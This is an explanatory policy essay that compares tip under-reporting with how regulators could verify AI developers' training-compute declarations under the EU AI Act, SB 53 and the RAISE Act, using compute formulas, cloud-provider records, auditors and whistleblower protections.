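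The 2026 paper assumes that customers tipped an average of 12 percent. It estimates unreported tips by multiplying each restaurant's revenue by that rate and subtracting the reported tips. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate. In the million-dollar restaurant described earlier, the true shortfall was $32,000, but assuming 18 percent made it appear to be $50,000. At 14 percent it would appear to be $10,000, and at 12 percent the staff would appear to have reported $10,000 more than they received. Twelve percent may be a sensible average for the whole industry, since revenue includes takeaway meals and other sales on which many people tip little or nothing.

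In a similar calculation, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, multiplied the revenue of all full-service restaurants, including chains, by a deliberately low tip rate of 10 percent and got $28 billion in tips. A rate of 12 percent would have added $5.6 billion, which is more than all the missing tips in the 2026 paper, though the two calculations cover different sets of restaurants.

So the Census figures are good evidence that billions of dollars went unreported, but not a reliable measure of the amount. They also leave out chains, hotels, bars and other places where workers receive tips. Workers across the country had about $38 billion in tips on their W-2s in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, but dividing the unreported amount by that total would be misleading because the total covers the whole economy and the Census figures cover only one part of the industry.

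### Reporting just enough

The 2026 paper is mainly about a rule that gives restaurants a reason to have some tips reported. Under federal law, an employer can pay a tipped worker as little as $2.13 an hour, provided that tips bring the total up to the ordinary minimum wage of $7.25. Talesara and Wickard (2025) explain in *The Tipped Minimum Wage* that if reported tips average less than the remaining $5.12 an hour, the employer must pay the difference. For a waiter who works 30 hours in a week, reported tips must reach $153.60 for the employer to avoid paying extra. The employer therefore has a direct financial interest in having that amount reported and much less interest in anything above it.

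If some waiters report just enough tips to reach the minimum wage, their figures will pile up at that amount, which economists call bunching. W-2 forms don't record hours, so they can't show an hourly tip rate, but they can show tips as a share of total pay. A waiter who earns $2.13 an hour in wages and reports $5.12 an hour in tips has 70.6 percent of total pay in tips, regardless of hours worked. The share is different in states with a higher minimum wage for tipped workers, and some states require employers to pay the full minimum wage before tips, so workers there don't need tips to reach it. Basker and colleagues found that reported tips followed these differences in the law, which would be unlikely if workers were simply reporting what customers gave them.

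Bunching accounts for few of the missing tips. The 2026 *Tip of the Iceberg* paper values it at nearly $63 million a year in 2018 dollars, or 1.5 percent of all missing tips. If the true total were closer to $8 billion, the share would be less than 1 percent. Most of the missing tips belonged to workers whose reports looked normal, so an official who searched only for suspicious clusters at the legal minimum would have missed nearly all the money, even though some of the cases found would have been real.

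Bunching was stronger at small employers, and it fell every year from 2010 to 2018. The timing fits the spread of card payments, because a waiter whose card slips show $8 an hour in tips can't easily report only $5.12. The IRS also receives the least information about small restaurants, since the smallest don't have to file Form 8027.

### What the records verify

Card records can verify that a restaurant's staff reported at least their card tips, which are the minimum their true total could be. For the restaurant with $1,000,000 in sales, that minimum is $126,000 of the $162,000 in tips, or 78 percent. Staff who reported less would contradict the card slips, as Fior D'Italia's did. But the minimum depends partly on the restaurant, which supplies the card-tip figure. To confirm that figure, an examiner has to look at the slips, which the IRS rarely does.

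For the remaining $36,000 in cash tips, the IRS still depends on waiters' diaries and examiners' assumptions. Cash tips shrink as customers stop using cash. If cash sales at this restaurant fell from 30 percent to 10 percent, with customers tipping at the same rates as before, card tips would rise to $162,000 and cash tips would fall to $12,000. The IRS would then have to estimate 7 percent of tips instead of 22 percent, without any change in the law or more audits. If the staff went on reporting $130,000, the IRS could now find most of the shortfall from card slips alone.

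## How is training compute calculated, and who must declare it?

A developer calculates training compute from other quantities, such as the number of chips it used or the size of the model, because it has nothing as simple to add up as a restaurant's card tip slips. Different methods give slightly different totals, and the developer also has to decide which work counts as training. European law requires developers to report the result. Under American state laws, they are expected to do the calculation but don't have to report it.

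### Who has to hand over a figure

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 51 sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must include supporting information, which in practice means an estimate of training compute. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, so it can lawfully contest the extra duties without understating its compute.

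A developer has to reserve chips long before a large run ends, so it usually knows early that the run will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer notify the Commission when it reserves the chips. The first figure the Commission sees may therefore be a forecast, whereas a waiter reports tips already received.

Article 53 and Annex XI require developers to document training compute, but not to publish the documentation. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that wrongly puts its total below the threshold therefore also escapes the duty to document it.

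The Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a rough test that treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The guidelines let developers choose how to estimate training compute, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was almost 1.2 × 10^25.

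California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers that also have annual revenues above $500 million, according to law firm DWT's summary, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. None of these duties requires developers to state how much compute they used to train a model.

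New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also imposes duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, without requiring them to declare how much compute they used. While it was still a bill, it also had a dollar threshold, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasts with the Californian draft, but amendments brought it closer to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the RAISE Act and SB 53 with a newer Illinois law as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A 2023 federal order did require developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

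Ritchie's statement that companies must know their training compute "for regulatory reporting" is right about Europe, but in California and New York a developer needs to know only whether its compute is above the threshold. A developer that publishes nothing under SB 53 is in effect declaring that it has trained no model above 10^26, but no official receives that declaration or the calculation behind it.

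*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a system in which companies disclose evidence about risks and government bodies can verify their claims. That works for companies that accept that the law covers them, but a company that wrongly places itself below the threshold makes no claims to verify. According to the report, California still has to decide which companies such laws should cover. In November 2026, the governor's office announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

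A draft federal bill written by Anthropic classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, the lower threshold that the company recommends, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk. Only a federal judge could then block a release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. California's legislators had already acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, in the findings of the statute reproduced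 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Law | Compute threshold | Must the developer hand over a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in the notification and in documentation for officials |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Press accounts mention no such duty |

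### Counting from the chips

One way to calculate training compute is to start with the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Newer models have long since overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, but Meta published nearly everything needed to calculate its training compute. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format that Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have done 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent of this maximum. At 40 percent, training took about 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

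This estimate is probably a little high. Meta's chips failed often, and the company said only that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the time. If the chip-hours include the interruptions, a tenth of them may have done no useful training, which would lower the total to about 4.0 × 10^25.

The peak speed is easy to get wrong. For the H100, Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. Someone who mistakenly took that figure from the data sheet would calculate 8.8 × 10^25 for the same model.

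### Counting from the model

The other method ignores the chips and starts with the arithmetic that the model requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on the intermediate values and how it depends on the parameters themselves. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

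Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and by 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly in attention, where the model compares each token with the others around it. Those comparisons don't involve parameters, so counting operations per parameter misses them. Meta used stretches of 8,192 tokens for most of the training. At that length, a standard approximation adds about 3 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to roughly 4.1 × 10^25. This is close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation. The omission grows with the length of the text, so the formula is less reliable for models trained on very long documents.

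The word "active" matters more, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have many groups of parameters but use only a few for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 for the active parameters, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

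### Comparing the two results

Erben and colleagues call the comparison of the two results a concordance test. For Llama, the results are 4.4 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25. The first is about 16 percent higher, and training interruptions and attention computation are more than enough to explain the gap.

The test is good at finding mistakes. Suppose DeepSeek had counted all of its model's parameters and declared 6.0 × 10^25 operations. The company reported 2.79 million chip-hours, and in that time its chips could have performed at most 2.0 × 10^25 operations, even at full speed in their faster number format. An official would know the declaration was wrong without knowing the chips' utilisation.

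Smaller gaps are harder to judge, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer's chip-hours might include failed starts that add a quarter to the total. Its chips might repeat some calculations to save memory, which can add a third to the operations. Long training texts might add another fifth that the simple formula leaves out. Together, these differences would double the figure (1.25 × 1.33 × 1.2 ≈ 2.0). A regulator could shrink the gap by prescribing exactly what each calculation must include, but would then have to update the instructions as training methods changed.

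The concordance test has a tolerance of a factor of two, so it can't detect the small understatement that would take a developer with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP below the EU threshold.

The two results are also less independent than they appear. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the model processes per second by about six times the number of active parameters, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. The chip-based calculation therefore already includes the model-based formula. If a developer measured utilisation this way throughout the run and used the average, the two totals would almost automatically agree. An official learns more by asking whether the utilisation is plausible for that type of chip and model, or by getting it from a hardware measurement.

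A developer could still pass the test with false inputs that are consistent with each other, so the test is much stronger if one input comes from someone else. A cloud provider's bill could supply the chip-hours. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but the published files don't show how many tokens it was trained on.

### What counts as training

Two developers with perfect measurements could still declare different totals for identical models if they counted different work, just as a restaurant's tip total depends on whether it includes service charges. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", which, under its preamble, covers activities intended to improve the model before release, such as pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. According to Orrick's *California's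 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, a list that doesn't include synthetic data.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another, and generating it can take more compute than the training itself. For example, by the usual formula, training a small model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU threshold. If a model with 500 billion active parameters generated all those tokens, that would take another 10^25 operations, at two per active parameter for each token, because generating text needs no backward pass. Including those operations puts the small model over the threshold. Under California's wording, the developer could argue for the lower figure.

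It is less clear how to count text that the developer generated and threw away. If the large model wrote four versions of each passage and the developer kept the best, the writing took four times the compute needed for the kept text alone. The small model never trained on the discarded versions, but selecting the best ones presumably improved it. Synthetic text that another company made and published raises a similar question, since the developer may not know how much compute it took.

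The large model in this example is a helper model, and it had to be trained too. Suppose that took 5 × 10^25 operations. If they count toward the small model's total, then every model that learns from the large model's output is over the EU threshold, however small it is. If none of them count, you can tell little from the small model's total about where its abilities came from. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed dealt with this separately, covering some models that learn from a frontier model's output if training them cost more than $5 million.

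Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a released model, with specific exclusions. What counts then depends largely on the meaning of "directly". It is fairly easy to decide whether to count the computation used to generate the training text, but harder to decide whether to count the computation used to train the model that generated it. They offer guidance on known techniques, but say that the Act's term would benefit from clarification and that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

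The same problem arises within a single model during reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on 2 trillion of them. The training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generating the attempts takes another 1.6 × 10^24, so a developer who counts only the parameter updates reports less than half the total. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a case study of training that depends on this kind of computation.

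Generating attempts is also inference, and it tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training does. A developer would overstate its total if it multiplied all its chip-hours by the utilisation from pre-training, and understate it if it mistook the attempts for ordinary inference and left them out.

To save memory, developers often let a chip discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed, which can raise the six operations per parameter to as many as eight. If two companies train the same model on the same data, but only the first has enough memory to avoid this, the first might perform 9 × 10^24 operations and the second 1.2 × 10^25. On a literal reading of "computation used for training", only the second is over the EU threshold, although the models are equally capable. Excluding repeated calculations seems more sensible, since the threshold is supposed to stand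 for capability, but an official who counts operations from the chips will include them. The same applies to work lost when a machine fails and the run restarts from an earlier copy. Training text that the model reads twice should still count twice, because the model can learn from it both times.

Developers also keep training models after release. If a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and its developer later adds 2 × 10^24, the cumulative total crosses the EU threshold months after the public began using the model. When a different company does the additional training, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

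SB 53 and the AI Act count each operation once, whatever the precision of the numbers, although chips can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. SB 53 also counts integer operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. A developer that switches number formats for ordinary engineering reasons could therefore change its legal total.

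### What outsiders can estimate

People outside the company use the same two formulas but have to guess the inputs. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), published by Our World in Data, charts the training compute of notable models since 1950. Most of the figures are indirect estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and Ritchie says half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers couldn't produce an estimate.

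Anthropic provided a rare test of such estimates on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of that year's Claude models took at most 10^26 operations to train, the same limit McCandlish gave. Kaplan added that many had taken considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. The limit covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread.

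In that thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed that initial training of the Opus 4 models, part of the Claude family, took about 3 × 10^26 operations. The formula gives that figure for 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After Anthropic's statement, he changed his guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations. He also lowered the utilisation he assumed, to keep his figures consistent with his beliefs about Anthropic's profit margins.

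Nesov's estimate for these models fell by a factor of four, from well above California's threshold to below it, and both versions had fitted the public evidence. His revised inputs aren't confirmed either. He chose them to fit a ceiling that Anthropic had announced, so their agreement with that ceiling isn't evidence that the announcement is true.

Kaplan was more forthcoming about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can predict or compress text after the first stage of training. He published a curve of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar curve the month before and suggested that developers use loss to help set common limits on progress. But loss can't replace a compute declaration, because a better algorithm lowers it without any extra computing, and the curve doesn't reflect reinforcement learning done after pretraining.

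A few days before Kaplan's article, Sacks had criticized the proposed federal threshold as about a hundred times too low. He was comparing it with leading frontier models, at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure is at least ten times what Kaplan reported for most Claude models, which appears to contradict his account.

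Kaplan's and Sacks's statements could both be true, because they cover different models. Kaplan's is about "most" of one company's releases in one year, so there could be exceptions. Nesov thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Sacks's figure is for leading models in general. He doesn't name any, and he could be referring to other companies' models. Kaplan's statement is better evidence, though, because Anthropic has the records of its own training runs, while the report of Sacks's remarks gives no source for his number.

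Each figure also supports its speaker's position on the federal bill. A threshold of 10^25 operations looks reasonable, as Anthropic argues, if capable models need less than 10^26, but far too low, as Sacks argues, if the leading models need 10^27.

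## What do cloud providers record, and are they independent of developers?

Compute providers keep records of what their customers use, and an official could compare these with a developer's compute declaration.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out this idea in detail in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wanted providers to keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers say about their computing, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. To find out what data the providers already had, they read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and held six interviews with commercial providers.

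### What a provider already has

| Record | What an official could infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and log-in locations | Who rented the chips | Who ultimately controls the customer |
| Type and number of chips | The highest speed the customer could reach | Whether the chips were busy |
| Chip-hours | The most operations the customer could have performed | How many it did perform, and for which model |
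| Network layout | Which chips could have worked on one job | Whether they did |
| Data traffic | Which machines worked together, and whether machines elsewhere took part | What the data was |
| Power draw | Whether the chips were working or idle | The exact number of operations |
| Activity inside each chip | How hard the chip worked | The model's size, data and purpose |

Only some cloud providers collect readings from inside the chips. Providers generally have everything else in the table already, because they need it to send bills, fix faults and catch fraud. They don't normally look at a customer's code or training data, so they have no direct record of how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on.

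Customers can give false personal details, but Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing records. This helps because chip-hours matter most for checking a declaration. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices usage, so an official would have to ask, for example, whether the total includes chips that a customer reserved but left idle.

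Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 50 days. The provider's records show 12 million chip-hours. If the official assumes 40 percent utilisation, the chips could have performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, or a model half that size on twice as many tokens. An official who only wants to know whether the model crossed the EU threshold doesn't need to know which of these the developer trained, but does need to know whether the chips trained only one model, and the provider's bill doesn't show that either.

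Few customers rent as much computing as the largest training runs need, so an official would have few accounts to examine. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. That looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the peak speed used earlier for Llama. Even 38,000 is far more than an ordinary business rents.

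### How this differs from a card processor's report

A payment company sends Form 1099-K to the IRS every year, even if no one suspects the restaurant. A compute provider's records are much more detailed than that form, but neither the AI Act nor the new laws in California and New York require providers to send them to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures from developers without setting up an independent technical check.

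The same paper treats the 2023 federal order, which also covered cloud companies, as evidence that reporting by providers is feasible in practice. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commerce Department's rule for those companies was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order. The draft shows that officials could write such a rule, but not that the reports would have been accurate or useful.

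The units differ too. Form 1099-K and the restaurant's tax return are both in dollars, but a provider counts chip-hours while a developer declares operations. The provider's bill therefore shows only the most operations the developer could have run, just as a wholesaler's record of the wine a restaurant bought shows only the most it could have sold.

Another difference is that in the tax system, the IRS does the matching itself. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, the developer would tell the cloud provider what it was using the chips for, and the provider would compare this with its own measurements. To protect trade secrets, the provider could keep the details to itself and contact the regulator only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Heim and colleagues also suggest, however, that regulators might require routine reports on large training runs.

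If providers reported only when they suspected something, they could easily shield a developer. A payment company that wanted to help a restaurant hide card sales would have to send the IRS a false form, but a cloud provider would only have to stay silent, and an official couldn't tell it from an honest provider with nothing to report. Routine reports on every customer above a certain size would solve this, but they would also give the regulator more information about companies that have done nothing wrong.

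Erben and colleagues propose that the EU regulator itself compare developers' declarations with reports from cloud providers. Providers would report what type of job a developer ran and how much computing it took. They think providers have the data and expertise to do this. The legal side would be harder, because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would have to enforce its law abroad or persuade other governments, above all the United States, to cooperate.

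They therefore also consider a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their providers to send usage data as proof of compliance. A developer with a true total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP might welcome the chance to prove it, but one that had under-reported would not ask, and officials could hardly punish it for declining a voluntary offer.

### Would privacy law and contracts get in the way?

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and many now sell services designed so that they can't. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three dominant providers. All three offer encryption, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep control of the keys. All three also offer confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a protected area that the provider's staff can't read.

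These safeguards hide the model and its training data but not the chip-hours, which the provider has to know to bill the customer.

Cloud providers' contracts could stop them from volunteering information about a customer's model, but not from obeying a law that requires a report. Amazon says it won't use or disclose customer content without consent, except to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft also responds to valid legal demands. Google's terms are less explicit about when it may access customer data.

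A US law would also have to be constitutional. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but this generally doesn't cover information they voluntarily give to others. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own business. Lu argues by analogy that the amount of computing a customer bought and the logs of its use would probably be unprotected too, while encrypted content would keep its protection.

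The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts, if the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks a rule requiring companies to report when a training run took place and how much computing it used would pass this test.

Lu is more doubtful about the Commerce Department's draft rule, which would have made cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. A provider would have had to judge what a model could do, possibly without being able to see the model, and courts might apply stricter review to a duty to give such opinions. She also thinks that forcing providers to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

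This last argument depends on treating encryption software as speech, which courts have accepted for some computer code but not all. No court appears to have ruled on a reporting duty for AI training. The argument about chip-hours is stronger because it concerns facts that providers already record for ordinary business reasons.

A statutory duty to report customers' identities, chips and chip-hours would therefore meet most of the legal objections in the United States. It would give officials an upper limit on each customer's computing with that provider. A duty to report how much of that computing went to training would be less secure legally. Whether a job was a training run is a fact, but a provider that can't see inside the job has to infer it from measurements, so its report would be partly a judgment. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the customer to say what the job was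 and the provider to report only the measurements.

In Europe, privacy law may be a smaller obstacle than jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues point out that data protection rules such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies.

### Why third parties usually report honestly

A law can require a provider to file a report but can't ensure that the report is true. Income tax has the same weakness, because an employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage than the worker receives and share the tax they save. If everyone could make and keep such agreements, employers' reports would be useless.

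*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) offers an explanation for why this seldom happens in large firms. A large firm needs accurate books to run efficiently, and many of its employees use them. Any one of those employees can expose a false report by showing the government the true figures, perhaps after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, or for a reward. An employee might also reveal the truth to a tax inspector by accident.

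A fraud is harder to keep secret when more employees know about it. Suppose each informed employee has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The fraud then has a 90 percent chance of staying secret for the year if ten employees know, 37 percent if 100 know, and less than 1 percent if 500 know. In Kleven and colleagues' model, a large enough firm therefore reports honestly even if audits are rare and penalties are low. Real employees are not fully independent, however, since people who work for the same employer may all keep quiet for the same reason.

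The theory fits some of the evidence on tips. Reports of just enough tips to reach the minimum wage were more common at small employers, where fewer people would have known the true figures. Kleven and colleagues also cite research finding that payroll taxes in Mexico are easier to enforce at larger firms. However, large and small firms differ in many other ways, including how often customers pay by card, so these patterns don't prove that fear of exposure keeps large firms honest.

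### Who would notice a false compute report?

Compute providers have the accurate records the theory requires, because they use chip-hours to bill customers and to decide how many more chips to buy. A provider that gave a regulator a false total would still need the true one to run its business.

It also requires many people who could recognise the report as false. Large training runs involve many people, and Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models credits several hundred. But while an employee can compare her wage statement with what she was paid, an engineer who knows how many chips a training run used may never see the compute declaration, since the AI Act doesn't require developers to publish it. The lawyer who submits the declaration may not know the number of chips.

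Even an employee who sees both figures might not be sure that anything is wrong, because a low declared total could have a legitimate reason, such as a decision that some of the synthetic data didn't count. So the number of people who could confidently expose a false declaration may be far smaller than the number who worked on the model. Regulators could put more people in that position at little expense by requiring developers to show the declaration, including its chip-hours and exclusions, to the engineers who ran the training.

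The relevant people at a provider are those who handle a large customer's account. A big cloud company may have many of them, while a small one that rents most of its chips to a single developer may have only a few.

### Providers that own a share of their customers

A card processor usually charges a restaurant a percentage of each sale, so it has no reason to understate sales. An independent compute provider also wants payment for every hour. A developer that wanted the provider to report fewer hours to a regulator than it billed would have to offer something in return.

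A provider that owns part of a developer stands to gain from the developer's success. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that closely linked companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They cited Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition authority, had opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

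Those ties had grown by the end of 2025, according to the companies' own announcements. The table shows them as of that date. Deals between these companies change quickly, so the stakes may be different now.

| Developer | Whose chips it used | Ownership tie |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own | Same company |
| Meta | Mostly its own | Same company |
| OpenAI | Microsoft's, Amazon's and others' | Microsoft held about 27 percent |
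| Anthropic | Amazon's and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow | Amazon had committed $8 billion, Google was a shareholder, and Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion |

A provider can depend on a developer without owning any of it. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A contract that size would give any provider a reason not to upset its customer, even if the provider owned no shares in that customer.

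Providers with such ties may still keep honest records. Google competes with Anthropic as well as investing in it, so it has less reason than a pure investor to cover up a violation. Amazon and Microsoft also have many other customers, including governments, who might leave a provider that had lied to a regulator. Even so, an official would be relying on a company with a financial interest in the developer's success.

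Provider records are least independent when a developer trains on its own chips. An official who asked Google's cloud business to confirm a declaration from Google's AI researchers would receive another document from Google, as if a restaurant processed its own card payments and sent the IRS the total. Erben and colleagues accept that provider data is less valuable in such cases. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal computing, so that a company can't avoid them by saying that it isn't its own customer. The resulting report would still come from the company being checked.

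Kleven and colleagues' theory offers some reassurance because it doesn't require the reporting firm to be an outsider. Employers report their own workers' wages, mostly accurately. By the same logic, internal records that hundreds of Google employees use could be more trustworthy than a report from a separate provider with twenty staff and one large customer. But a worker may want her employer to report her full wage, for instance because her pension depends on it, while engineers have no similar reason to want their company to declare a higher compute total.

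### Outside auditors

Heim and colleagues propose closer supervision of cloud providers, including spot checks. For linked companies, they suggest extra outside scrutiny and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, possibly with the loss of operating licences as a penalty. They also raise the possibility of using competition law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. Most of this would take governments years, and competition law couldn't easily separate Google's researchers from chips that Google built for them.

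An outside auditor could start sooner. At a company that owns its data centres, the auditor could compare the declared chip-hours with chip purchases, electricity bills and the logs engineers use every day. Making all of these match a false declaration would be harder than altering a single report.

The largest American AI companies have agreed to hire auditors, though not necessarily to check declared training compute. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of the developer xAI. In December, the administration's AI task force set a deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI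 task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December, but the accord has no penalties for missing the date, as *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes.

It is not yet clear whether these audits will cover training compute. The auditors' stated task is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor could do that without asking how many chips trained the model, for example by testing whether the model gives dangerous advice or by checking that the company follows its own safety procedures.

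The accord is not yet a check on compute declarations, but it could become one. The companies also have January dates for control standards and board reviews, and the standards could include compute records. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Even if an audit did cover compute, an auditor hired by the company would have some reason to accept the company's explanation of a low figure, because it would want to keep the company as a client. Regulators could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor themselves or by requiring the auditor to send its findings to them as well as to the company.

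### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblowers matter most where a developer owns its chips, since no outside provider has a record and everyone who knows the truth works for the developer. In Kleven and colleagues' theory, the threat that one of these employees will talk makes the developer's report believable. That threat is weak if employees expect to lose their jobs for talking.

The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest a whistleblower programme for employees of developers and cloud companies, with secure channels for anonymous reports. They leave the regulator to decide whether compute reporting needs measures beyond the directive. Most large developers are American, and a European directive may do little for an engineer in California whose employer dismisses her for reporting.

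California's SB 53 has its own whistleblower protections, but they cover only employees of large AI developers whose work deals with the risk of serious safety incidents. An accounts clerk at a cloud company who noticed that a customer's bill didn't match its declaration would have to rely on more general employment law. The clerk would have no declaration to compare the bill with unless the developer had reported to the EU or published a figure.

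Rewards might also help. The IRS pays some informants a share of the tax it recovers, which gives employees a reason to risk their careers. A regulator could likewise pay informants a share of any fine for a false compute declaration. An informant with access to the training logs could also tell officials what the chips were doing, which even an honest provider's bill doesn't show.

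## What can chip and power measurements show?

Measurements of the running hardware might show whether the chips were training a model, which a cloud provider's bill can't show. Training uses electricity, memory and network cables in a different pattern from inference, and in 2026 several researchers tested whether an outsider could recognise that pattern.

| Where the instrument sits | What it reads | How training stands out | Who controls it |
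|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, about once a second | A typical combination of readings over time | The chip's operator, through its software |
| On the chip's power cable | Electric current, thousands or millions of times a second | A brief dip each time the model's parameters change | The inspector, who needs access to the machine |
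| At the edge of the building | Total power, or (with a network tap) the data that enters and leaves | Power that rises and falls in a steady rhythm | The inspector, or both sides together for a tap |

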